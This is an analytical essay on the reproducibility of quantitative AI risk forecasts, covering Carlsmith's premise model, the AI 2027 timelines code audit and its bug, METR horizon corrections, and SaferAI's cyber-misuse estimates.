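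The model has its own version of the mixing problem. To show how far Carlsmith's reviewers disagree, it fits a curve to their answers on each premise and then draws from the six curves independently. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that the result shows a 50% chance that an expert would put the risk below 1%, but it gives the reviewers' median as 9.15%. The lower figure describes hypothetical experts made by combining separate answers. A reader can avoid this by selecting one reviewer at a time, but the model has no correlation setting to keep the answers linked while adding uncertainty.

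Checking the model also depends on particular software. The browser version needs no installation, but it runs on Analytica's online platform. The desktop program requires Microsoft Windows. Its free edition can open the model, run it and change its inputs, but it can only build models of up to 101 objects, and this one has about 150. Anyone who wants to test a different structure, such as one with a seventh step or a link between two premises, would probably have to buy a commercial edition or rebuild the model in other software.

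The creators chose Analytica so that people who can't program could understand the model. They reasonably consider ordinary computer code opaque to most experts on the subject. But a diagram in a proprietary program is harder than code to search, compare with an earlier version or run automatically thousands of times. These problems are smaller here than they would be for a complicated model, because anyone can multiply Carlsmith's six numbers on a calculator. Publishing a plain table of the inputs and formulas beside the interactive version would remove most of the difficulty.

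### Whether these are the right six premises

Releasing data cannot settle whether Carlsmith divided the problem correctly. People may give moderate probabilities to every step of a long argument, either from caution or because they forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. At 70% per step, six steps give an overall probability of 12%, while three give 34%. Carlsmith acknowledged these problems with multi-step arguments and added an appendix to guard against them.

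Soares also objects to the direction of the argument. In his view, catastrophe is what happens unless many things go right. If survival required six conditions, each with a 70% chance, the probability of catastrophe would be 88%. Someone who cautiously answers 70% to every question can therefore arrive at a 12% risk if the questions list the steps to disaster, or 88% if they list the steps to safety. When the answers are multiplied to give the chance of survival, adding uncertainty lowers the median of that chance and so raises the median risk rather than reducing it.

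The Analytica model's creators point out that a list of conditions for survival has its own bias, because it leaves little room for people to muddle through without a plan, as they have with earlier threats. Participants in a workshop on the model thought Carlsmith's version leaned towards optimism, but did not want simply to replace it with the pessimistic one.

They also had trouble with individual steps. A quiet takeover, in which AI systems gain power through legal means, might never cause the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise. If alignment is difficult but not impossible, careful developers might already have deployed safe systems that could help stop dangerous ones, so a forecaster has to average over very different scenarios before answering the later questions.

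Other analysts divide the risk differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates having the wrong goals from seeking power to achieve them, while Carlsmith's third premise combines the two. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* warned that a narrow definition can lower an estimate by moving some dangers into another category. For example, Carlsmith's 5% would not include a disaster that competing AI systems caused without any of them seeking power, even if it killed as many people as a disaster caused by power-seeking.

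As a partial test, Froolow merged some of the steps and found fewer very low products but almost the same geometric mean. This combined answers people had already given, so it did not test how they would respond to fewer questions. Researchers could give half of a new panel the six premises and the other half a shorter or reversed version. A large difference between the two groups' results would show that the breakdown affects the estimate, but not which breakdown describes the world better.

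## The AI 2027 timelines forecast: what outsiders found in the public code

Carlsmith's first premise was about when very capable AI systems would become possible. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much more detailed forecast of this alongside *AI 2027*, its month-by-month story about AI overtaking people. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading company would have AI that could do all of its coding. It gave no probability of harm, so it is an input to risk assessments and not a risk assessment. But Lifland and Jurkovic built it in much the same way, by drawing values at random from experts' ranges and combining them. They also released the code, which outsiders audited in detail.

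### Two models of when a superhuman coder arrives

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. With 5% of its computing budget, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Both models in the AI 2027 timelines forecast use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI systems tasks after measuring or estimating how long each one takes a human. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. In early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

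In the simpler model, called time horizon extension, the forecasters extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a superhuman coder. They disagreed widely about how long that horizon had to be. The brackets give 80% ranges, and a year means 2,000 hours of work.

| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
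| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that they stay the same | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that they get slower | 10% | 10% |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |

The AI 2027 timelines forecast also sped up progress in every run to account for AI's help with AI research, and subtracted about a month because companies have better models internally than the public does.

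Lifland gave more weight to the other model, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when an AI system scores 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The best human could score roughly that with eight hours per task. The forecasters then estimated how long AI would take to progress from there to month-long projects, large codebases, work without feedback, and so on. Lifland's median was 18 months for the first of these steps, and his medians for the rest add up to 24.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic drew the gaps with a correlation of 0.7, so a run with one large gap tended to have others, whereas Froolow drew the answers for each step independently.

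The simpler model gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The benchmarks-and-gaps model gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic, and 2032 for three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the models, the overall medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. 2027 was one of the most likely single years, but it was not an overall median in any of these forecasts.

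### Why every doubling fits into 45 months

Lifland and Jurkovic's parameter table states that, if growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same rule is in the code. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9^n approaches zero and the total time approaches 10T. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings finish within 45 months, or by about the end of 2028, and the horizon becomes infinite. The starting horizon and the horizon needed don't affect this limit. The table applies the rule to the forecasters' central values, before any adjustment for cost or for AI's help with research.

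| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Doublings | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 9.9 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 minutes | 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 234 | 44.8 |

A Reddit user found that changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds left the most likely arrival date at mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

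*Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, by thezvi, argues that the forecasters chose their probabilities of acceleration for the AI systems of 2025, so the model did not need to work for a system with a time horizon of only nanoseconds. That is a fair defence of the fourth row, but the first three rows use the forecasters' own values, and in those rows the 10% rule makes the most uncertain parameter almost irrelevant. Raising the horizon needed from 1.5 months to 1,200 years adds five years to the forecast at a constant doubling time, but only one year under the 10% rule.

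### Where the code and the write-up differed

The most detailed audit is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist. titotal went through the roughly 300 lines of code and rebuilt the curves from them. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published.

One mismatch between the write-up and the code concerned RE-Bench. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which predicted a score of 1.5 between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation never used that curve. It used date ranges that the forecasters had typed in, which were September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first accused them of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised. The remaining complaint is that readers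 would have thought the dates came from the benchmark data, when they came from the forecasters' judgement.

A graph in *AI 2027* that members of the group later shared as the forecast's prediction also differed from the model. The caption gave 15% as the amount by which each doubling got easier, while the model used 10%. At 15%, all the doublings finish within 30 months instead of 45. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Lifland confirmed that the simulation had not produced the graph, which was only meant to give a rough idea of the model. After comparing it with actual runs, he agreed that it was not representative.

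The most serious mismatch was in the formula for how much AI speeds up research. Jurkovic thought AI tools were making algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster than without them, but when titotal ran the simulation backwards, it implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. titotal attributed this to an equation that titotal considered unjustified. In December 2025 the forecasters added a note to the write-up admitting a bug in the same equation.

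Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research by 1.1 today and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists, and let x be the share of the distance covered. The forecasters had meant only AI's contribution to grow exponentially:

- intended: 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x
- in the code: 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

Halfway there, the intended multiplier is 1.87 and the code's is 3.06. Further back in time, the intended multiplier approaches 1, which is right for a world without AI tools, while the code's falls towards zero, which is why titotal's backwards run made the past look so slow. The forecasters estimated that the bug had made their median date for a superhuman coder about nine months too early.

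titotal had therefore found the symptom six months before the forecasters reported the cause. The write-up contained almost no equations, so an outsider could see what the code did but not what its authors had meant it to do, and could not tell a slip from a modelling choice.

### Weak reasons for the curve

Other objections would apply even if the code had matched the write-up. titotal thought the forecasters had given little reason to expect accelerating growth, and even less to expect the particular curve they used.

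One of their arguments was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion. If companies held older models longer before release, the true gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower.

Another argument was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this holds for language models, which learn from examples and have seen far more short tasks than long ones. thezvi found the argument plausible, since somebody who can sustain a project for a year has solved most of the problems of sustaining it for ten. Neither had measurements to support their view. titotal also misstated what the rule implies, writing that the one-month to two-month step would be 60% easier than the one-day to two-day step. The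 two steps are about five doublings apart, and if each doubling is 10% easier than the last, the later step would be about 40% easier (0.9^5 is 0.59).

The historical data can't show which growth curve is right. When METR's chart had 11 data points, titotal fitted two different curves to it, each with three parameters. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a later re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, reached the same conclusion.

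titotal was less convincing about the RE-Bench curve. The forecasters had assumed that scores would level off at about 2.0, and when titotal let the data choose the ceiling, the curve levelled off near the scores AI systems had already reached. But known solutions to the tasks score 1.0, about twice that ceiling, so the forecasters had good reason to overrule the fit. titotal did not believe the lower ceiling either, and was using it to show that the data alone could not supply one.

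### Disputed parameter values

titotal objected most strongly to the 10%, which the forecasters had fixed without a range or an explanation. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the doublings finish within 90 months if each takes 5% less time than the last, and within 22.5 months if each takes 20% less. The starting horizon of 15 minutes also had no range, although METR's chart showed error bars.

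The 4.5-month doubling time was a compromise between METR's figures of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024. titotal wanted the forecasters to estimate the long-term trend, because the recent speed might be a blip. thezvi replied that this assumes there is a normal rate to return to, which is the point in dispute. With a 7-month doubling time, the limit of ten doubling times rises from 45 months to 70.

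In the benchmarks and gaps model, the forecasters lowered the median doubling time to about 3 months by the date of the 1.5 score, partly because growth might have accelerated by then. They used this lower value even in runs where growth was supposed to be exponential, which titotal considered inconsistent because the doubling time doesn't change under exponential growth.

### What the authors accepted and what they defended

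Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied publicly and awarded titotal a $500 bounty. They agreed that the graph was misleading, dropped the argument about release dates, and said it might be better to remove RE-Bench from the model. They also promised to explain that the "exponential" runs accelerate too, because AI speeds up research in every run. The write-up now includes dated notes on several of these points and a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

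The AI 2027 forecasters still held that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They argued that some important factors have no data, and that guessing at them produces a better forecast than leaving them out. They considered their model the least bad one available and thought that publishing it let others see and criticize their reasoning. Lifland's revised versions still gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Even without any built-in acceleration, the chance stayed above 10% if the other assumptions held.

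thezvi agreed that the criticisms affected the dates more than the general picture. But the percentages come from the models in dispute, so they can't show that the objections are unimportant. Being the least bad model is a good reason to publish it, and says little about how far anyone should rely on it. Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median significantly, then edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

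### From the May 2025 update to the AI Futures Model

Lifland had already revised both models, mainly at the suggestion of another outsider, Peter Johnson. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the simpler model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in benchmarks and gaps. He released the changes to the code and estimated the effect of each one from 5,000 simulation runs:

| Change | Time horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
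|---|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns in software research | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| Acceleration may begin at longer horizons, not only at the start | 5 months later | 1 month earlier |
| A range for the 10% | 1 month later | 1 month later |

Replacing the fixed 10% with a range, as titotal wanted, barely changed either median. The treatment of research speed mattered far more, although critics had paid more attention to the curve that goes to infinity. titotal thought the revised treatment of acceleration was no better justified than the old one, and withheld judgement on the rest because most of the new equations had no written explanation yet.

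In December 2025, the group replaced both models with a single one, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that covers both the arrival of automated coding and what follows it. In the new model, full automation of coding arrives about three to five years later than in the earlier ones, in large part because the group now expects AI to speed up research less before that point. The nine-month bug affected the same part of the calculation, but this shift is several times larger, so most of it must reflect changed assumptions.

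The new model has a public website with a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. The question of infinite horizons was still among the topics of AXRP's *50* (2026), an August podcast interview with Lifland.

Anyone citing the forecast needs to say which version they used. Lifland's first revision is dated 7 May 2025, but the group did not put it on the website until June. The group has also edited the original page in place. In a copy on another forum, titled *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the forecasters still give a substantial chance of superhuman coding "in 2027", where the current page has "by and in 2027".

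### Would a journal have caught the errors?

In *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen took titotal's findings as support for his long-held view that arguments about AI catastrophe need traditional peer review and formal modelling. Reviewers chosen by an editor could have demanded corrections before anyone relied on the forecast. Instead, almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within a few weeks of its release, and most of them probably never saw the critique.

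thezvi called Cowen's demand absurd, since titotal was a peer and the critique was a review. It was also fast, arriving about two months after publication. A journal might have taken a year, which is a long time for a forecast about 2027. But public review of this kind depends on attention. titotal had intended to ignore *AI 2027* and looked at the code only because the story kept spreading, with one video about it reaching millions of views. An equally flawed model that nobody talks about may never get such a reader.

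Journal referees would probably have asked for equations and a justification for the 10%, because both omissions are obvious from the text. They would have been less likely to find the bug, which a careful physicist had examined without recognizing it as a bug. Review before publication doesn't guarantee that errors are caught, either. The group said that hundreds of people had reviewed the text of *AI 2027*, though some saw only parts of it, and the NRC eventually judged the original peer review of WASH-1400 inadequate. The best protection against this particular bug would have been to write down the intended formula and pay somebody to compare it with the code before release, which might have been a better use of the $500.

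### When the input data change

A forecast can also change because somebody corrects the data behind it. METR estimates a system's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until 3 March 2026, METR's code included a penalty on large values of β that made every curve slightly too flat. As METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

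The penalty had made 50% horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones, so removing it also flattened the trend between them. It had generally made 80% horizons, which Lifland and Jurkovic used, too short. A modeller who corrected for the penalty by cutting every horizon by 20% would therefore have adjusted the 80% figures in the wrong direction.

The effect on a forecast can be small. Suppose a series shows six doublings in two years, or one every 4 months, but the last value turns out to be 20% too high. The corrected series has 5.7 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, and under the 10% rule the horizon becomes infinite after 42 months instead of 40. METR's other uncertainties are larger. It estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, at just under 12 hours, but at 7 hours and 11 minutes when it left out public tasks. Still, a reader who doesn't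 know which values the modeller used can't tell whether the forecast already includes the two-month correction.

METR had also changed the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 that take at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Because the correction came after version 1.1, the label "1.1" covers two sets of results. A modeller therefore has to record the version of the analysis code, or at least the download date, as well as the version of the tasks and whether the figures are 50% or 80% horizons. METR makes this possible by publishing its code, raw data and a dated list of changes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

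Repeating the original calculation also requires a fixed starting date. titotal noticed that the AI 2027 code seemed to take this date from the computer's clock, so the same file might give a different answer a week later.

Versions matter just as much when checking the forecast against later results. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes in March 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic's central values give an 80% horizon of about 80 minutes by February 2026 if the doubling time stays constant, and about 95 minutes if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Both figures exclude any speedup from AI help. METR's longer-term trend gives about 40 minutes. METR's corrected figures imply about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, between that trend and the forecast. But the 15 minutes comes from the original tasks and uncorrected code, while the 70 minutes comes from the new tasks and corrected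 code, so the change of method could explain part of the apparent growth. A fair test would first recalculate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure with the newer version.

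## SaferAI's cyber risk models: which parts are public

In December 2025, SaferAI published the formulas and reasoning behind its models of AI-assisted cybercrime, along with one baseline model with nearly every source and assumption written out. It did not publish the individual answers of the experts who estimated how much AI helps attackers. The AI 2027 forecasters did almost the opposite, releasing working code with few equations to explain it.

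In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) model nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimate the expected annual damage in US dollars, with and without AI. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but publish them so that specialists can pinpoint where they disagree.

### Six steps to a yearly loss

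The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. With four security specialists, Murray and colleagues settled on nine:

- phishing by amateurs;
- data theft followed by extortion;
- the sale of stolen access;
- attacks that overload an online service;
- ransomware against small firms;
- ransomware against large firms;
- sabotage of small infrastructure;
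- sabotage of large infrastructure;
- espionage by a leading state.

SaferAI kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This selection partly explains why it found that the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, so the finding doesn't show how often AI helps cybercriminals in general.

The second step is to divide each scenario into the usual four factors (attackers, attempts, success rate and damage). The third is to estimate baseline values for these factors in attacks made without AI, using police reports, security companies' figures and past cases. One specialist reviewed each of the nine baselines.

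The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues looked at more than twenty benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is a set of 40 security puzzles, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward. It has no difficulty ranking, so SaferAI made one with the help of language models and had a specialist check part of it.

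In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor for an imaginary AI system that can solve every task up to a certain difficulty. In the sixth, the analysts fit curves to these estimates and run the Monte Carlo simulation. They report results for the best AI systems of late 2025 and for a future system that can solve even the hardest tasks.

The benchmarks are poor indicators of some factors. The experts had to estimate the size of ransoms from an AI system's performance on Cybench, although neither benchmark tests persuasion. Murray and colleagues chose Cybench because some of its puzzles involve cryptography, and strong encryption might improve a criminal's bargaining position. They concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

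Real systems also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of came from a system that had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. To turn this into a single level, they added the ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the first, whose ranks total no more than that. This run was the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks total 105, so they treated the system as able to solve those 14 and nothing harder. It had solved only two of them, plus three much harder tasks.

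### Nine experts and one scenario

SaferAI ran a small pilot of the elicitation in March 2025, covering one benchmark, Cybench, and one risk factor. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes the pilot as a direct mapping from Cybench scores to risk estimates. The December study used two benchmarks, and it covered ten quantities because it split the probability of success into steps and the damage into ransom and recovery costs.

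For the larger study, SaferAI approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked only on the scenario of ransomware against small firms. In the other eight scenarios, language models playing the role of experts estimated AI's effect, and one specialist checked those estimates for implausible values.

The nine experts followed SaferAI's two-round variant of a Delphi study, known as the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), with an online workshop between the rounds. In each round, every expert had to consider ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, and give four numbers and a written rationale for each of the 50 combinations. If every expert answered everything, the two rounds produced 3,600 numbers and 900 rationales. Murray and colleagues published summary statistics, charts of the combined results and a summary of the workshop, but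 no table of the individual answers.

Their own statistics show why such a table would be useful. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for all five capability levels on one quantity. Murray and colleagues mention both cases but don't report dropping either, and an outsider can't tell how much they affected the result.

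Individual experts' answers could matter a good deal, because each expert supplies a ninth of the simulated draws. In the human estimates, the mean risk was above the range containing the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high values must have pulled it up. If eight experts' answers implied $200 million a year and the ninth's implied $5 billion, the mean would be about $730 million, and the ninth expert would account for three-quarters of it. The Livermore earthquake study had a similar problem with ground-motion expert 5, but its readers could see which expert was responsible.

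The workshop summary does describe the experts' arguments. Some thought AI would increase the number of attackers by bringing in new groups. Others replied that the main barrier to entry is gaining the trust of established criminals, which AI doesn't remove. AI could let groups attempt more attacks by speeding up the slowest technical work, but they might not want the attention this would attract. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at coding would be good at negotiating a ransom. Outsiders can't match these arguments to numbers, so they can't tell whether the experts who stressed trust between criminals gave low estimates, or how many experts changed their minds.

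### Recalculating the ransomware model

The baseline for ransomware against small firms is much better documented. Its appendix gives the sources for each factor, the arithmetic and the reasons for choosing one figure over another. Another appendix gives the language models' estimates for the same scenario with AI. The table below shows both sets of figures. In the right-hand column, the success rate is the product of the published probabilities for each step, and the damage is the recovery cost plus the expected ransom (the average ransom multiplied by the chance that the victim pays).

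| Factor | Without AI: most likely value (90% range) | With the AI of late 2025: most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11.0% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 |
| Product | $104 million | $258 million |

Murray and colleagues round the damage to $0.8 million, which gives a baseline of $102 million a year. By this simple multiplication, AI raises the risk by a factor of about 2.5. Murray and colleagues use logarithms to measure each factor's share of the increase, and by that measure the success rate accounts for 59%.

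In Murray and colleagues' simulation, the most common value of total risk with AI is $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. This value isn't comparable to the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of most likely values and the simulated value is the peak of a very lopsided distribution. Their closeness therefore doesn't show that AI made no difference. Murray and colleagues measure uplift in total risk by dividing the mean with AI by the mean without it. They show these ratios in charts, but their table of simulated results doesn't include the means.

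The baseline appendix is detailed enough for an outsider to dispute particular inputs. Murray and colleagues counted only groups that both encrypt a victim's files and steal data. They put that share at 40%, from the source whose figure was easiest to apply. In three other sources, 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases involved data theft. Some of those cases may not have involved encryption, so the figures measure slightly different things. Still, using 83% would give about 19 groups instead of 10 and roughly double the baseline. Raising the share of victims who pay from 30% to the 56% in one survey would raise the baseline by only 18%.

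The number of attempts is less well supported. Murray and colleagues derived one estimate from past successes. They took three or four successful attacks per person per year, assumed that 10% of attempts succeed, and multiplied by ten people to get 350 attempts per group. But their own figure for the success rate is 6.4%, which would give about 550 attempts, above the top of their range.

Another problem has the opposite effect. Most of the historical figures count successes per affiliate, meaning a criminal who rents ransomware from its makers, but elsewhere in the appendix an affiliate is a whole group. If three or four successes is the total for a group, its members together make only about 55 attempts a year, which is below the bottom of the range. The success rate cancels out when these attempts are converted back into successes, so the annual damage is $28 million if the figures are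 per group and $280 million if they are per person. The published figure of $102 million lies between the two. Outsiders can work out this tenfold difference from the appendix, but not which reading is right.

Some of the fitted curves also seem not to match the baseline table. The analysts fit a PERT distribution with its peak at 10 to the number of groups. If that curve stays above zero, its 5th percentile can't be much below 3, but the table gives 1, so the simulation must have used a different curve from the one the table describes. Matching the upper end of the range would put the mean at about 18 groups, which by itself would raise the $102 million to $184 million. One attack step has nearly the same probability at both levels of AI, yet its 90% range is 70% to 95% in the baseline table and 71% to 88% in the simulated results. Either the simulation used other inputs or the fit was poor,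 and the fitted parameters would show which.

One contradiction affects the human estimates directly. To represent current AI on BountyBench, Murray and colleagues wanted the hardest task the experts had considered that was no harder than the task ranked 14th. They chose a flaw in the chat program LibreChat, which they rank 13th in their explanation but 16th in their table. Their full list has different LibreChat flaws at 13 and 16, and the description in the table matches number 16. If the table is right, they should have chosen the task ranked third under their own rule, and the published human estimate for current AI is based on a system that is too capable. Anyone with the experts' answers could correct this in a few minutes.

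### When a narrower range looks like a lower risk

In the models, the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk in two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and state espionage. One explanation is that the simulated experts' estimates rested on the assumption that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues give a statistical explanation. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean when the baseline has a long upper tail.

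In the earlier PERT example, damage ranged from $1 million to $15 million, with a peak at $2 million and a mean of $4 million. If an estimator keeps the peak but lowers the maximum to $3 million, the mean halves to $2 million, even though the estimated damage from a typical attack has not changed.

For these two scenarios, Murray and colleagues published only summaries of the models and charts of the results. Without the fitted distributions, outsiders can't check whether the apparent fall in risk disappears when each baseline keeps its shape and only its peak moves.

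### The release, layer by layer

Murray and colleagues promised to release the experts' rationales, the language models' prompts and code, and an interactive tool for viewing the results. SaferAI has since said that the code for the simulated experts is available and that it would release all nine fully estimated models within months. As of October 2026, that release is unconfirmed.

| Layer | Ransomware against small firms | The other eight scenarios |
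|---|---|---|
| Model structure | Published, with reasons for including each step | Summaries |
| Question wording | General form published; full questionnaire unconfirmed | Prompts for language models promised with the code |
| Evidence shown | Baseline, sources and benchmark tasks published | Baselines promised |
| Raw estimates | No table of the nine experts' answers | No human estimates of AI's effect exist; simulated ones promised |
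| Rationales | Summaries published; full versions promised | Some described in the text |
| Exclusions | Rule for skipping steps published; no record of dropped answers | No record of dropped answers |
| Aggregation rule | Published | Published |
| Fitted distributions | Types of curve published, without parameters | Types of curve published, without parameters |
| Code | Simulated experts' code available; simulation code unconfirmed | The same |
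| Outputs | Percentiles for simulated experts; charts for human ones | Charts |

An outsider can redo the baseline multiplication with a calculator and roughly re-analyze the language models' estimates for one scenario. Outsiders can't re-analyze the nine experts' estimates of what AI changes or rerun the simulation that uses them, and these estimates are the part of the study that nobody could have looked up elsewhere.

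SaferAI acknowledges that it hasn't yet tested the models against incident data, though the baseline appendix includes one comparison with an outside total. The ten groups in the model would together collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Murray and colleagues assume that these groups contain 100 of some 3,000 people in the business and that everyone earns about the same, which gives $600 million worldwide. A company that tracks cryptocurrency payments put the total for 2024 at $813 million.

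The match suggests that the model has the right order of magnitude for ransoms, but the figure of 3,000 people is itself an estimate. The comparison also leaves out recovery costs, which make up 80% of the damage in the model.

### Asking a second panel

Repeating the elicitation is the most realistic way for outsiders to test the human estimates. SaferAI estimates that one scenario costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks. At that rate, human panels for all nine would cost about $90,000 and take well over a year if one team ran them in turn. That is cheap compared with a reactor study, but expensive for a volunteer who only wants to check an existing estimate. Recruiting specialists may be harder than funding the panels, since four out of five approached for the first panel didn't take part.

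The new organisers would need the exact questions, the briefing and the five benchmark tasks for each quantity. They would also need to present the questions in the same way. The first panel saw all the tasks for a quantity together, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this encouraged experts to raise their estimates steadily from the easiest task to the hardest. A panel that saw one task at a time might give less evenly spaced estimates, even if its experts held the same views about AI.

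Even a complete file of answers would leave out much of what happened between the rounds. Superforecasters led the workshop and helped the group examine its disagreements. If an expert moved from 40% to 60%, the file would show the change, but not whether new evidence, a clearer explanation of the question or a confident colleague caused it. A recording would show more, but experts might speak less freely if they knew outsiders would hear it. A facilitator's guide and a log of the points discussed and the organisers' clarifications would give a second team most of what it needs without identifying anyone.

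The fairest comparison between two panels would use their first-round answers, which the experts gave before any discussion. If the panels agreed in the first round and differed in the second, the workshops probably caused the difference. Checking this would require SaferAI to release both rounds, as the earthquake committee did for its workshop on ground motion.

### Whether narrow questions hide disagreement

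When SaferAI presented its method on an online forum, a commenter questioned whether experts should answer such narrow questions. The commenter suggested giving security specialists a full description of an AI system and asking them directly how much annual damage to expect. Two benchmark scores provide little information about a system such as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, and specialists who knew more about it could use that knowledge in their estimates.

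SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier to reason about and that groups agreed on them more readily. It also cited a textbook on elicitation, which refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down improved estimates. It accepted that these studies are old and may not carry over to AI, and that any gain from better answers might be lost when the model combines them.

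The commenter thought easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on each step but would disagree about the total, some of them must disagree with the model that connects the steps. The organisers chose that model, so their result leaves out the experts' uncertainty about it. SaferAI answered that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions keep them thinking about the same one. It added that letting experts use their own interpretations might be useful because it would average over more assumptions, but it hadn't tested this.

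Both are partly right, and the experts' linked answers would partly show how much each point matters. Experts who roughly agree on each step can still disagree widely on the product. If one expert is 30% higher than another on each of ten quantities that are multiplied together, the first expert's total is almost 14 times the second's. With the linked answers, anyone could calculate the total implied by each expert's own numbers and see how far apart the nine totals were.

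Nobody seems to have asked the experts for a total, so their answers can't show whether they would have accepted those totals. Froolow's survey on existential risk asked for both an overall figure and the steps, and the respondents' direct answer was higher than the product of the steps. SaferAI would like to use both approaches in future to check the detailed model against direct estimates, but has so far lacked the time and money. It could start by adding one question about total damage to the next panel, which would take little time or money. If an expert's direct estimate were ten times the calculated one, the organisers could ask what the model had missed.

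The commenter also objected that links between the factors were missing. Profitable attacks attract more criminals, but mounting losses would also lead firms to spend more on defence, and governments or AI companies might intervene. SaferAI accepted this limitation. It could model the links with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one, but the experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the result worse.

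The direction of a link between two inputs matters as much as its strength. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be 3% or 10%, and the number of groups is equally likely to be 5 or 15. If the two are independent, their product has an expected value of 0.65. The expected value rises to 0.83 if high success attracts more groups, so that 10% always goes with 15, and falls to 0.48 if high success provokes a crackdown, so that 10% always goes with 5.

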